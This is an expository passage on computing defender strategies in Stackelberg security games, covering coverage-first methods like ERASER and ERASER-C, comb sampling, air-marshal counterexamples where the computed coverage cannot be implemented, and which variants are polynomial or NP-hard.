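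In this game, it is also realistic to assume that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor. Slightly reducing coverage of the first target makes it the attacker's single best choice, and the defender's expected loss barely rises. Guo and colleagues' example, in which no small adjustment worked, depended on a guard who had to cover three targets together.

Later exact methods for harder games still use ORIGAMI, because it gives a quick bound on how well any schedule could do.

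### Why identical guards can always deliver the coverage

All these methods choose coverage first and leave the actual assignments for later. This works because of the shape of the region they choose from,

$$P=\Big\{c\in[0,1]^n:\ \sum_t c_t\le m\Big\}.$$

With one guard and two targets, $P$ is a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which represent the guard staying idle, protecting the first target and protecting the second. Any point in the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, and the weights can be used as the probabilities of choosing each option. For example, the guard achieves coverage $(0.5, 0.3)$ by protecting the first target with probability 0.5, protecting the second with probability 0.3 and staying idle with probability 0.2.

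The same holds for any number of targets and guards. Every point in a bounded region with flat sides is a weighted average of the region's corners, so it is enough to prove that every corner of $P$ is a complete assignment, with coverage of 0 or 1 at each target. A corner cannot be the midpoint of any line segment inside the region. Suppose that some point of $P$ has a fractional coverage probability.

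If two targets $i$ and $j$ both have fractional coverage, the defender can move a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ from $i$ to $j$, or from $j$ to $i$. The total stays the same, so both new points lie in $P$. The original point is halfway between them, so it is not a corner.

If only one target has fractional coverage, the total is not a whole number, so it must be below the whole number $m$. That target's coverage can then be raised or lowered slightly, so the original point is again a midpoint.

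So every corner has coverage of 0 or 1 at each target, with at most $m$ ones, and is therefore a joint schedule. Kiekintveld and colleagues sketch a slightly different proof for the case where every guard is in use and coverage totals exactly $m$. They count how many constraints must hold exactly at a corner and find that at most one coverage probability could be fractional. But a single fractional probability would make the total fractional, and $m$ is a whole number. *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker–Defender Attrition Game* (2025) gives the region both with idle guards allowed and with every guard deployed.

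By Carathéodory's theorem, a point in $n$ dimensions can be written as a mix of at most $n+1$ corners. A defender with 100 targets and 10 guards can therefore produce any feasible coverage with a lottery over at most 101 of the 17 trillion joint schedules.

### Drawing the assignments

The proof shows that a suitable lottery exists but gives no method for finding it. Kiekintveld and colleagues computed theirs with another linear program, which had one unknown for every joint schedule and so had the same size problem as the original one. Korzhyk and colleagues avoided this problem in 2010. They write the probabilities as a table with a row for each guard and a column for each target, then use the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem to split the table into a weighted average of tables containing only zeros and ones. Clanin and Bhattacharya (2022) point out in *Additive Security Games* that the running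 time grows as $n^{4.5}$. For 1,000 targets, that is on the order of $3\times10^{13}$ steps.

Identical guards allow a much simpler procedure, comb sampling. It comes from Tsai, Yin and colleagues (2010), in *Urban Security*, who were placing guards on a city road network and tested their methods on part of Mumbai's. The steps are short:

1. Lay the coverage probabilities end to end along a line. In the example, the first target occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.765, the second from 0.765 to 1.471 and the third from 1.471 to 2.
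2. Draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1.
3. Mark the points $u$, $u+1$, $u+2$ and so on, one for each guard, like the teeth of a comb.
4. Send a guard to each target whose stretch contains a mark.

With two guards there are two marks, and the example has three possible results:

| Random number $u$ | Target at $u$ | Target at $u+1$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.471 | 1 | 2 | 0.471 |
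| 0.471 to 0.765 | 1 | 3 | 0.294 |
| 0.765 to 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.235 |

The first target has a guard in the first two rows, with total probability 0.765, as required. The second has a guard in the first and last rows, which gives 0.706, and the third in the last two, which gives 0.529. No target can get two guards, because its stretch is at most 1 long and the marks are exactly 1 apart. If the coverage adds up to less than $m$, a mark sometimes falls beyond the end of the line, and that guard is not assigned to any target.

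This method predates security games. Statisticians call it systematic sampling and trace it to a 1949 paper by Madow. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses it for lotteries that award research grants, where each proposal must win with a set probability and the number of winners is fixed. The method needs only two passes over the list, so its running time is proportional to $n$.

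Comb sampling uses at most $n+1$ different assignments, which could help an attacker who recognizes them. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, suggest shuffling the order of the targets before every draw. The coverage stays the same because the procedure works for any order, but the number of possible assignments becomes exponentially large. Shuffling would change nothing in the small example, because two guards leave one of the three targets uncovered each day, and the coverage probabilities therefore already determine how often each pair comes up.

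### How large a game they can solve

Kiekintveld and colleagues compared their methods with DOBSS, the program used in the Los Angeles airport system and the fastest general method at the time. They ran the tests on a computer with two gigabytes of memory and generated random payoffs for each target. Each player's rewards were whole numbers between 0 and 100, and the penalties were between −100 and 0.

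| Method | Targets | Guards | Time | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOBSS | 20 | 5 | 4.68 minutes | average of 20 |
| ERASER | 20 | 5 | 0.002 seconds | average of 20 |
| ERASER | 3,000 | 25 | 13.3 minutes | average of 20 |
| ORIGAMI | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1.51 hours | 1 |

DOBSS ran out of memory on games with more than about 20 targets. Even with 20 targets, five guards can be assigned in 15,504 ways. The game with 3,000 targets has more than $10^{60}$ possible assignments, and ORIGAMI solved games of that size in seconds. A version of ORIGAMI written as a mixed-integer program was also fast on smaller games, but it became slower than ORIGAMI as the games grew towards 40,000 targets and 1,000 guards.

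On real data from Los Angeles airport, ERASER took 0.23 seconds and DOBSS, the older method, took 0.94. DOBSS was fast enough for a game that small, but ERASER's speed advantage matters in larger games.

Random payoffs are a weak test, however. *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025) proves that they make security games unrealistically easy for the defender. In its model, unguarded targets have random payoffs, the worst possible loss is 1, and guarded targets are worth nothing to either side. With $T$ targets, a single guard can reduce the defender's expected loss to the order of $1/\sqrt{T}$ while working only about that fraction of the time. Among thousands of random targets, there is nearly always one that attracts the attacker but would cause the defender almost no loss, and the defender only has to steer the attacker towards it. Real targets rarely include one like this, since the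 flights that attackers value most are usually the ones the defender most wants to protect.

This matters little for ORIGAMI, whose running time is at most of order $n^2$ whatever the payoffs are. ERASER's running time depends on how quickly a solver can settle the yes-or-no unknowns, so its 13.3 minutes may not carry over to games with realistic payoffs. Solving one linear program per target avoids that uncertainty.

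### What the methods assume about the attacker

All the methods above assume that the defender knows the attacker's payoffs. A real defender may face either a terrorist group or a lone smuggler and know only how likely each is. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, reports that finding the best commitment against several possible types of attacker is NP-hard, even if the guards are identical and each can protect any single target. He and his colleagues have an algorithm for the version in which both sides move at once. It seems fast, but they cannot prove that it always finishes in polynomial time. In ordinary two-player games, by contrast, the best commitment is easy to compute and the Nash equilibrium is hard.

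The methods also assume a single attack. With several simultaneous attacks, the defender's best commitment may not be a Nash strategy, so the defender has to know whether the attacker observes the defender's strategy before attacking. Clanin and Bhattacharya show how to compute the Nash equilibria in time proportional to $n^3$ when the guards are identical.

Finally, the attacker may know the probabilities but must not see the day's draw, meaning which targets are guarded that day. Xu and colleagues give an example with four targets and two guards. If the attacker can't see the draw, the best coverage is 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and the defender's expected payoff is 0. One lottery with this coverage guards the first two targets together two-thirds of the time and the other two together otherwise. An attacker who can see whether the first target is guarded then knows where both guards are, and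 the defender's payoff falls to −4/3. Spreading the same coverage over all six pairs of targets raises it to −8/9. The best lottery against this attacker always guards the first target and gives −1/3. Coverage probabilities alone no longer determine the defender's payoff, because the attacker also learns from which targets are guarded on the same day. Xu and colleagues prove that the best-response problem, finding the single most valuable joint schedule, becomes NP-hard in this setting, even with identical guards.

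### What the proof assumes about the guards

The proof that every coverage in $P$ is implementable, and the use of $P$ to describe the game, rest on these assumptions:

- The number of guards is fixed and whole. With a budget that could buy 2.5 guards, a corner of the region could have fractional coverage.
- Protection is all or nothing. A target with a guard is fully covered, whichever guard it is, and a second guard adds nothing, so one probability per target describes everything that matters to either player.
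- A guard protects one target at a time. The proof moves a little coverage from one target to another and leaves the rest alone. A marshal on an outbound flight also covers the return flight, so any change to one changes the other.
- Any guard can protect any target, and any $m$ targets can have guards on the same day. Otherwise, the coverage that leaves one target may not be able to reach another, as with Chicago marshals and New York tours.

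ERASER-C, the extension that IRIS used for air marshals, drops the last two assumptions but still solves for probabilities before looking for assignments.

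## Why do those methods give wrong answers when resources differ?

Kiekintveld and colleagues' ERASER-C extends ERASER with two features needed to schedule air marshals. A resource can take a schedule that covers several targets, and each type of resource can take only some schedules. With both features, the program can return coverage that no randomized assignment of resources to schedules can produce, and its output doesn't show when this has happened.

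### What ERASER-C adds

Let $h_{s,\omega}$ be the probability that a marshal of type $\omega$ flies tour $s$. The program sets it to zero for tours that the type cannot fly. Adding up the types gives $q_s$, the probability that anyone flies the tour, and adding up the tours that include flight $t$ gives the flight's coverage $c_t$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
q_s &= \textstyle\sum_{\omega} h_{s,\omega}\le 1 &&\text{for every tour } s,\\
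c_t &= \textstyle\sum_{s\ni t} q_s\le 1 &&\text{for every flight } t,\\
\textstyle\sum_s h_{s,\omega} &\le R(\omega) &&\text{for every type } \omega,
\end{aligned}
$$

where $R(\omega)$ is the number of marshals of type $\omega$. The lines about the attacker are the same as in ERASER.

The program is very fast because it has one unknown for each pair of a type and a tour, and none for joint schedules. Kiekintveld and colleagues tested it on a week of public flight data with made-up marshals and payoffs, a game with about 85,000 joint schedules. ERASER-C took 1.57 seconds, while DOBSS, the older method, ran out of memory after seven minutes.

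The error comes from the second line of the program, which adds tour probabilities to get a flight's coverage. Suppose two marshals are each on a certain flight half the time. If they always alternate, the flight has a marshal every day. If they choose independently, it has one 75% of the time, and if they always travel together, 50%. Adding the probabilities is correct only if the marshals alternate perfectly, and the program assumes that they do so on every flight at once.

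Kiekintveld and colleagues knew that this could fail. They note in a footnote that, in their version, every schedule has two targets and there are no "odd cycles". If you draw a dot for each flight and a line for each two-flight tour, an odd cycle is a closed loop with an odd number of lines, such as tours that pair flight 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 1. If every tour pairs an outbound flight with a return flight, each line crosses from one group to the other, so every loop has an even number of lines. They say that schedules with odd cycles need extra constraints, and leave the analysis to future work.

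### Four flights and two marshals

A year later, Korzhyk and colleagues published an example that satisfies both limits and still fails. Flights 1 and 2 are outbound, and flights 3 and 4 are returns. Marshal A can fly {1, 3} or {2, 4}, and Marshal B can fly {1, 4} or {2, 3}.

ERASER-C's constraints allow each marshal to fly each of their two tours half the time. Flight 1 then gets 0.5 from A's tour {1, 3} and 0.5 from B's tour {1, 4}, which adds up to 1. The sums for the other three flights also come to 1, so the program reports that every flight always has a marshal.

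There are only four ways to send both marshals out:

| Marshal A flies | Marshal B flies | Flight with two marshals | Flight with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 and 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 |

Every day, one flight has two marshals and another has none. For example, when A flies {2, 4}, B would have to fly {1, 4} to cover flight 1 and {2, 3} to cover flight 3, and B can't fly both. Since at most three flights a day have a marshal, the four coverage probabilities add up to at most 3, so the highest equal coverage the defender can give all four flights is 0.75. The defender achieves this by choosing each row of the table with probability 1/4.

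Letting a marshal fly only part of a tour, as Korzhyk and colleagues do, does not raise this figure, because a shorter tour never covers more flights. The best even coverage falls to 0.5 if marshals must fly whole tours and no flight may carry two of them, because none of the four rows is then allowed. One marshal has to stay at home each day, and the other covers two flights.

If either marshal could fly any of the four tours, one could take {1, 3} and the other {2, 4}, and every flight would have a marshal every day. ERASER-C's answer would then be correct. So the error in this example comes from the difference between the marshals. A user who checked only for long tours and odd cycles would miss the error.

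The proof for identical guards fails here. It showed that any fractional coverage was halfway between two other feasible points, so the region's corners were all real assignments. With the four tours at 0.5 each, raising A's {1, 3} by a small $\varepsilon$ means lowering A's {2, 4} by $\varepsilon$, because A has no spare time, and lowering B's {1, 4} by $\varepsilon$, because flight 1 is full. The opposite move would raise both {2, 4} and {1, 4} by $\varepsilon$. Both tours include flight 4, so its total would become $1+2\varepsilon$, above the limit of 1. The point is therefore a corner of the program's region, even though it isn't an assignment that anyone can carry out.

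### Errors that also affect identical marshals

Other failures occur even when all the marshals are identical. *Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules*, by Jain, Kardeş and colleagues, gives an example with five flights and three marshals. The tours are {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}, {4, 5} and {1, 5}, which form a ring. ERASER-C can give each tour a probability of 0.5, which uses 2.5 marshals and gives every flight a coverage of 1. But the example allows only one marshal per flight, and any three of these tours include two that share a flight, so at most two marshals can fly. They cover four flights, so the highest coverage that all five flights can have equally is 0.8.

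This example depends more than the previous one on the rule that two marshals cannot share a flight. If they could, they could fly {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {4, 5} and cover every flight. The reported coverage would then be achievable, although not with the tour probabilities in the program's solution.

Korzhyk and colleagues give a case with identical marshals where ERASER-C's method fails even under looser rules. It has six flights, three marshals and six two-flight tours, which form two separate rings of three flights. The method again gives every tour a probability of 0.5 and every flight a coverage probability of 1. Covering a whole ring takes two marshals, so three marshals can cover one ring completely and only two flights of the other.

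Longer tours can also lead to wrong answers, even when the marshals are identical. Suppose two identical marshals can fly the tours {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 4, 6} and {3, 5, 6}. Each flight is in two tours, so giving each tour a probability of 0.5 makes every flight appear fully covered. But any two of the tours share a flight, so the marshals can cover at most five of the six flights.

The table compares the examples under two sets of rules. The loose rules let a marshal fly part of a tour and let two marshals share a flight. The strict rules forbid both. Each figure is the highest coverage that every flight can receive equally.

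| Example | Marshals | Reported | Real, loose rules | Real, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four flights | 2 unlike | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Four flights, any marshal on any tour | 2 identical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring of five flights | 3 identical | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Two rings of three flights | 3 identical | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Four tours of three flights | 2 identical | 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 |

The first and last rows have the same structure. In the four-flight example, each assignment uses up a marshal's day, an outbound flight and a return flight. If we relabel the two marshals as two extra flights, A's tours become {A, 1, 3} and {A, 2, 4}, and B's become {B, 1, 4} and {B, 2, 3}. These are the same four three-flight tours with different labels. Non-identical marshals with two-flight tours therefore behave like identical marshals with three-flight tours.

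This also explains why differences between marshals cause no errors in simpler games. *Playing Stackelberg security games in perfect formulations* (Bustamante-Faúndez, Bucarey and colleagues, 2023) cites a result by Budish and colleagues that probabilities are always implementable if the limits can be sorted into two families in which any two limits either share no assignments or one contains the other.

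Marshals who differ but each protect a single flight meet the condition, with one family of limits on marshals and one on flights. Identical marshals flying out and back also meet it. One family holds the limits on outbound flights and the limit on the total number of marshals, which contains them all, and the other holds the limits on return flights. When marshals flying out and back differ, a third family may be needed, because a marshal's limit can partly overlap the limits on both outbound and return flights, as in the four-flight example. The condition then gives no guarantee. Adding the right extra constraints would repair the program, but no short list of them is likely to work in general, because the problem is NP-hard.

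### What this does to the defender's plan

In Jain and colleagues' five-flight example, an attack on any flight gives the defender 1 and the attacker −1 if a marshal is on board, and −5 and 5 if not. With these payoffs in the four-flight example, ERASER-C calculates that the defender can expect 1 and the attacker −1. The best feasible rota gives them −0.5 and 0.5. If staying at home is worth 0 to the attacker, attacking is the better choice, but ERASER-C's result implies that it is worse.

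When no flight may carry two marshals, the program can overstate the optimal payoff but never understate it, because every real rota satisfies its constraints. If marshals must fly whole tours but may share flights, it can also understate the payoff. Suppose two identical marshals can each fly the tour {1, 2} or {2, 3}. If they take different tours, they cover all three flights. ERASER-C counts two marshals on flight 2 as a coverage of 2, which it forbids, so it gives flights 1 and 3 a coverage of only 0.5 each.

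The user also has to turn the probabilities into assignments. ERASER-C returns no distribution over joint schedules, as Jain and colleagues point out, and the published descriptions of IRIS do not explain how it coordinates the marshals when it draws a sample schedule. Coordination matters even when every tour has the right probability. If A and B in the four-flight example choose their tours independently, each flight has coverage of 0.75, the best possible. Suppose instead that half the time A flies {1, 3} while B flies {1, 4}, and the rest of the time A flies {2, 4} while B flies {2, 3}. Each tour still has probability 0.5, but both outbound flights now have coverage of 0.5 and both returns have coverage of 1. An attacker who strikes an outbound flight can then expect a payoff of 2.

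The program's mistake can also send marshals to the wrong place. Suppose there is a third marshal, C, who can fly {2, 4} or a separate tour {5, 6}. An unprotected attack on flight 5 or 6 is worth nothing to either side, and the other payoffs stay the same. ERASER-C calculates that A and B already protect the first four flights completely, so it assigns C to {5, 6} every day. In reality, the first four flights have coverage of at most 0.75, and the attacker can expect 0.5 from striking one of them.

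Under the loose rules, C should fly {2, 4} on 60% of days. On those days A takes {1, 3}, so all four flights have a marshal. Their coverage rises to 0.9, flights 5 and 6 drop to 0.4, and the attacker expects to lose 0.4 whichever flight is attacked. The numbers are invented, but this could happen wherever the program overestimates the protection of one group of flights and so treats a marshal as free to go elsewhere.

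### Two tempting shortcuts

Treating every marshal as able to protect any flight would let a scheduler use the methods for identical resources, at least when each marshal protects one flight, but the resulting coverage may be impossible to achieve. In the earlier example, eight marshals are in Chicago and two are in New York. Suppose that ten valuable flights leave New York and ten minor ones leave Chicago. If the marshals were interchangeable, all ten could protect the New York flights, giving each flight a coverage of 1. Only the two New York marshals are available there, so the actual coverage is 0.2 per flight. ERASER-C gets this case right because it limits each type of marshal separately.

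In the four-flight example, the shortcut might produce a plan that sends one marshal on {1, 3} and the other on {2, 4} every day. B can't fly either tour. If A takes {1, 3} and B stays home, flights 2 and 4 never have a marshal, and an attacker who watches for a while will notice. Giving B the legal tour {1, 4} every day still leaves flight 2 unprotected. The shortcut is still useful as an upper bound, because extra abilities can't hurt the defender. If the plan for interchangeable marshals is not good enough, no real plan will be.

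The opposite shortcut is to use only the tours that every marshal can fly. The remaining game has identical resources, so differences between marshals can't cause errors, but odd cycles and longer tours still can. The restriction also wastes much of the defender's ability. If marshals must fly whole tours, neither A nor B flies, because they have no tour in common. The same happens with marshals from different cities, because every tour starts in the marshal's home city. Under the loose rules, A and B can each protect any single flight, so they can cover two of the four flights each day, for a coverage of 0.5 on every flight.

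For the four-flight example under the loose rules, the approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | Reported coverage | Real coverage of the least protected flight |
|---|---|---|
| ERASER-C | 1 | 0.75 with well-chosen assignments, less otherwise |
| Treat the marshals as identical | 1 | 0 if they fly {1, 3} and {2, 4} every day |
| Use only shared abilities | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best real rota | 0.75 | 0.75 |

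### How much does it matter in practice?

Kiekintveld and colleagues acknowledged that ERASER-C can return coverage that no mixed strategy produces, but added that with realistic data, even simple heuristics could generate assignments that "closely approximate the optimal coverage probabilities". Jain and colleagues' later article on the deployed systems, *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning*, says that the program finds a strong Stackelberg equilibrium but does not mention these limits.

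The reply was probably right for the flights IRIS handled at the time. According to Jain, Kardeş and colleagues, IRIS covered only international flights, and each tour had one departure and one return. Tours start and end in the marshal's home city, so if each airport has only one office, marshals from different offices never cover the same flight. The limit on the number of Los Angeles marshals, for example, then contains the limits on all flights leaving Los Angeles, so two families of limits are enough. Each office becomes a separate problem with identical marshals and no odd cycles, and the marshals can carry out ERASER-C's coverage exactly.

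None of these papers makes this argument, and it fails once marshals can reach each other's flights. That could happen if two offices serve one airport, or if a New York marshal may connect through Chicago. Jain, Kardeş and colleagues say that tours with more than two flights are common on domestic routes, which accounted for over 90% of US airlines' flights. They warn that ERASER-C can be wrong for long tours and for flights that do not divide into departures and arrivals. They do not mention the four-flight example, which has neither feature, although they cite the paper it comes from.

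The evidence for "closely approximate" is also thin. Kiekintveld and colleagues don't name the heuristics, say how they measured closeness or give any figures. They report only time and memory for their experiments. Even if the average error is small, the schedule could have a serious weakness, because the attacker looks for the weakest flight. In a week with 2,571 flights, the number in the first IRIS trial, lowering coverage on four flights from 1 to 0.75 would change average coverage by less than 0.0004. With the payoffs above, an attacker who found one of those flights would expect to gain 0.5 instead of losing 1.

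A heuristic could also match ERASER-C's coverage closely and still be far from the best feasible plan, if that coverage was wrong. Checking this requires the exact optimum for the same game, which the paper does not compute.

The comparison in which IRIS beat uniform and weighted randomization does not settle the question either. Tsai and colleagues scored the other methods relative to IRIS, which they set to 100%. They don't say whether they computed the IRIS score from the coverage the program reported or from the coverage that sampled schedules delivered. If they used the reported coverage, any overstatement would have made IRIS's lead look larger than it was.

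Outside researchers can't easily repeat the test, because the real payoffs are secret.

Choosing coverage first remained common after the counterexamples appeared. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) reports that security games researchers often solve for coverage alone "with the hope that it would be implementable". Its own program adds constraints that allow only implementable coverage. In *Branch-and-price with novel cuts, and a new Stackelberg Security Game*, Bustamante-Faúndez, Bucarey and colleagues (2024) warn that ERASER may return coverage that no defender can carry out. The defender then has to go back to probabilities over complete joint schedules, they write.

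## Which versions are easy to solve, and which are hard?

ERASER-C skips the joint schedules, which makes it fast but also causes its errors. Korzhyk and colleagues worked out in 2010 which security games can be solved by a method that is both fast and correct, and which almost certainly can't. This depends on how many targets a schedule covers and on whether the resources differ.

### What makes a problem hard

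With $n = 100$ targets, a polynomial-time method that takes $n^3$ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$. Running time is measured against the size of the input. The input of a security game lists only the targets and their payoffs, the resources, and the schedules each resource can take. It does not list the joint schedules, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of resources, so a method that goes through them one by one does not run in polynomial time.

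P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. For example, filling in a large Sudoku may take very long, but checking a completed one is quick. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, report that whether P equals NP was still an open question in late November 2026, after 55 years, and that most computer scientists believe the two differ. Even a proof that they are equal might not provide a method fast enough to use.

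Researchers usually show that a new problem is NP-hard with a reduction, a fast procedure that turns any case of a known NP-hard problem into a case of the new one with the same answer. A fast method for the new problem would then solve the known one too. A reduction proves that some cases are hard, but typical cases may still be easy.

### The table

Korzhyk and colleagues' results apply to games with one attack and one possible attacker, in which a guard may cover part of a schedule.

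| Largest schedule | Identical resources | Unlike resources |
|---|---|---|
| One target | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Two targets, one from each of two groups | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Any two targets | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Three or more targets | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The second row describes marshals who fly out and back, with outbound and return flights as the two groups. All the NP-hardness results in the table hold even for zero-sum games.

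### One target per guard

The problem stays easy to solve when guards differ, as long as each guard protects a single target, as when police officers can patrol only near their own station. The defender solves one linear program for each target $t^*$ that the attacker might strike, as with identical guards. The unknowns are now $c_{\omega,t}$, the probability that guard $\omega$ protects target $t$, for every target that guard can protect. The probabilities for each guard must add up to at most 1, as must the probabilities for each target.

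A lottery over joint schedules can always produce these probabilities, by the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem. If the table of guards and targets has no negative entries and no row or column adds up to more than 1, the table is a weighted average of tables of zeros and ones, each with at most one 1 in any row or column. Each of those tables is a joint schedule, and its weight is the probability that the lottery picks it.

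Suppose guard A can protect any of three targets, guard B can protect only targets 2 and 3, and the linear program returns these probabilities:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Guard B | not allowed | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

If the guards drew their targets independently, both would be at target 2 on 18% of days and at target 3 on 8%. Coverage would then be 0.72 at target 2 and 0.52 at target 3, instead of 0.9 and 0.6, so the lottery must never send both guards to the same target.

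Start with A at target 1 and B at target 2. Guard A spends half the time at target 1, so it might seem that this pair could have probability 0.5. But then only half the days would be left, and target 3 needs a guard on 60% of days. The pair can therefore have a probability of at most 0.4. On all the remaining days, one of the guards must be at target 3, which settles the rest:

| Guard A | Guard B | Probability |
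|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | Target 2 | 0.4 |
| Target 1 | Target 3 | 0.1 |
| Target 2 | Target 3 | 0.3 |
| Target 3 | Target 2 | 0.2 |

The same rule works for tables of any size. At each step, the defender picks an assignment that includes every guard and every target with no time to spare, and gives it as much probability as the rest of the table allows. Korzhyk and colleagues cite an algorithm that does this in polynomial time and uses at most on the order of $(m+n)^2$ assignments for $m$ guards and $n$ targets.

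The theorem holds for much the same reason as the result for identical guards. Suppose a table contains fractional probabilities, and picture a graph with the guards on the left, the targets on the right, and a line for each fractional probability. Following the lines gives either a loop or a path whose two ends each have only one fractional line. In both cases, the defender can alternately add and subtract a small $\varepsilon$ along the lines. A loop crosses between the sides an even number of times, so the changes cancel at each guard and target. On a path, they cancel everywhere except at the ends, where the totals are not whole numbers and are therefore below 1, which leaves room for the change. The defender can make the opposite change too, so the table lies halfway between two others and is not a corner of the region. Every corner therefore has only zeros and ones.

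### Two targets per guard, when the guards are identical

For identical marshals who fly out and back, Korzhyk's doctoral thesis *Security Games* (2013), which gives the proofs in full, uses the same theorem with a different table. The rows are outbound flights, the columns are return flights, and each entry is the probability that some marshal flies that pair. The table doesn't need to record which marshal, because they are identical.

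Each table of zeros and ones must also use no more marshals than the defender has. A slightly stronger version of the theorem shows that if the probabilities add up to at most a whole number $m$, the defender can choose tables with at most $m$ ones each. Extra rows and columns account for marshals who cover a single flight. ERASER-C's probabilities can therefore be implemented with identical marshals on two-flight round trips.

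Economists have studied the same question for lotteries that assign school places or university courses. In *Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms*, Budish, Che and colleagues (2013) proved the condition on two families of limits, which they call a bihierarchy, that we used in the last section to explain ERASER-C's errors. In one of their examples, four students compete for places at three schools. The first school has two places and must admit exactly one of students 1 and 2. The limits on students form one family and the limits on schools form the other, with the rule about students 1 and 2 nested inside the first school's limit. A lottery can therefore implement any probabilities that respect the limits.

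Their proof, in *Online Appendices for Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms* (Budish, Che and colleagues, 2012), represents each limit as a row of zeros and ones, with ones marking the assignments it counts. If the limits form a bihierarchy, every square block of the resulting matrix has determinant 0, 1 or −1. Hoffman and Kruskal showed in 1956 that the corners of the region then have whole-number coordinates.

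If each guard protects one target, the defender can therefore add many practical rules and the solution will still be implementable. For example, the rules might require at least one guard somewhere in terminals 1 to 3, or allow at most one trainee at each terminal.

When every row and column has a limit, as in most assignment problems, the condition is also necessary. If the condition fails, some whole-number limits allow probabilities that no lottery can produce. Sinha and colleagues apply both results to security games.

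If a game's constraints form a bihierarchy, the defender can safely choose probabilities first. Some games without a bihierarchy are still easy to solve another way.

### Identical guards and any pairs of targets

If identical guards can cover any pairs of targets, the tours may form odd cycles, and the probabilities may be impossible to implement. Korzhyk and colleagues still find the exact answer in polynomial time by returning to the linear program with one unknown for every joint schedule and solving its dual.

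The dual is a second linear program with the same optimal value, in which the unknowns and constraints swap roles. Here it has only $n+1$ unknowns, but one constraint for every joint schedule. The ellipsoid method, a way of solving linear programs, can solve it despite the many constraints, given a fast routine that takes a proposed solution and either finds a constraint that the solution breaks or confirms that there is none.

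For a security game, this routine has to solve the best-response problem: find the joint schedule whose targets have the highest total weight. If $y_t$ is the dual's unknown for target $t$, the weights are

$$w(t)=y_t\,\big(U_a^u(t)-U_a^c(t)\big)\quad\text{for } t\neq t^*,$$

$$w(t^*)=U_d^c(t^*)-U_d^u(t^*)-\big(U_a^u(t^*)-U_a^c(t^*)\big)\sum_{t\neq t^*}y_t.$$

Covering any target other than $t^*$ is useful because it makes that target less tempting. Covering $t^*$ itself helps the defender if the attack comes, but may also drive the attacker elsewhere, so its weight can be negative. A guard then leaves $t^*$ out of the schedule, which the rules allow. (The published formula omits the first difference in $w(t^*)$. This doesn't affect the argument, which works for any weights.)

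With schedules of two targets, the best-response problem is a form of weighted matching. The defender chooses up to $m$ pairs or single targets with the highest total weight, and no target may appear twice. If two tours share a flight, one marshal can drop it. Fast algorithms for weighted matching exist even when the pairs form odd cycles.

Choosing the best tour first can lead to a worse total. Suppose four flights have weights 2, 3, 3 and 2, and two marshals can each fly {1, 2}, {2, 3} or {3, 4}. The best single tour is {2, 3}, which is worth 6, but the second marshal can then add only 2, for a total of 8. Flying {1, 2} and {3, 4} gives 10. Matching algorithms find the better answer because they can revise earlier choices.

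### Why unlike guards make pairs hard

Korzhyk and colleagues prove the hard entries for two-target schedules by a reduction from satisfiability, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each variable to true or false. For example, the formula "(x or y) and (not x or y)" is true whenever y is true. Each part in brackets is a clause, and all the clauses must be true at once.

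The reduction turns a formula with $V$ variables and $C$ clauses into an air marshal problem:

- Each variable gets a ring of $2C$ flights, with a two-flight tour between each pair of neighbours. The tours around the ring are alternately odd and even.
- Each variable also gets $C$ "plus" marshals, who can fly only the even tours in its ring, and $C$ "minus" marshals, who can fly only the odd ones.
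- Each clause becomes a separate two-flight tour. The plus marshals for x can fly it if the clause contains "x", and the minus marshals can fly it if the clause contains "not x".
- There are also $C(V-1)$ spare two-flight tours that any marshal can fly.

This makes $2CV$ marshals and $4CV$ flights, so the marshals can cover every flight only if no two of them overlap. To cover a ring without overlap, either all the plus marshals or all the minus marshals have to fly it. If some of each fly it, two of them are on the same flight, as in the four-flight example where ERASER-C fails.

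The choice of which marshals fly a ring therefore determines whether its variable is true or false. If the minus marshals for x fly its ring, x is true, and the plus marshals are free to cover the clauses that contain "x". If the plus marshals fly the ring, x is false. The marshals can cover every flight if and only if some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies every clause.

The example formula produces eight marshals and 16 flights. Setting y to true means that its minus marshals fly its ring and its two plus marshals cover the two clauses. Either group of x's marshals can fly x's ring, and the other group takes the two spare tours.

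If the defender gets 1 when the attacked flight has a marshal and 0 otherwise, the defender's best possible payoff is 1 exactly when the formula can be true. Randomizing doesn't help, because a flight is certain to have a marshal only if every joint schedule the defender might draw covers it.

The reduction uses two types of marshal for every variable, so the number of types grows with the formula. It doesn't show that the problem is hard for a service with a small, fixed number of home cities. It also requires that marshals of different types can reach the same flights, which was probably not the case for the international tours that IRIS handled.

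### Why three targets are hard even for identical guards

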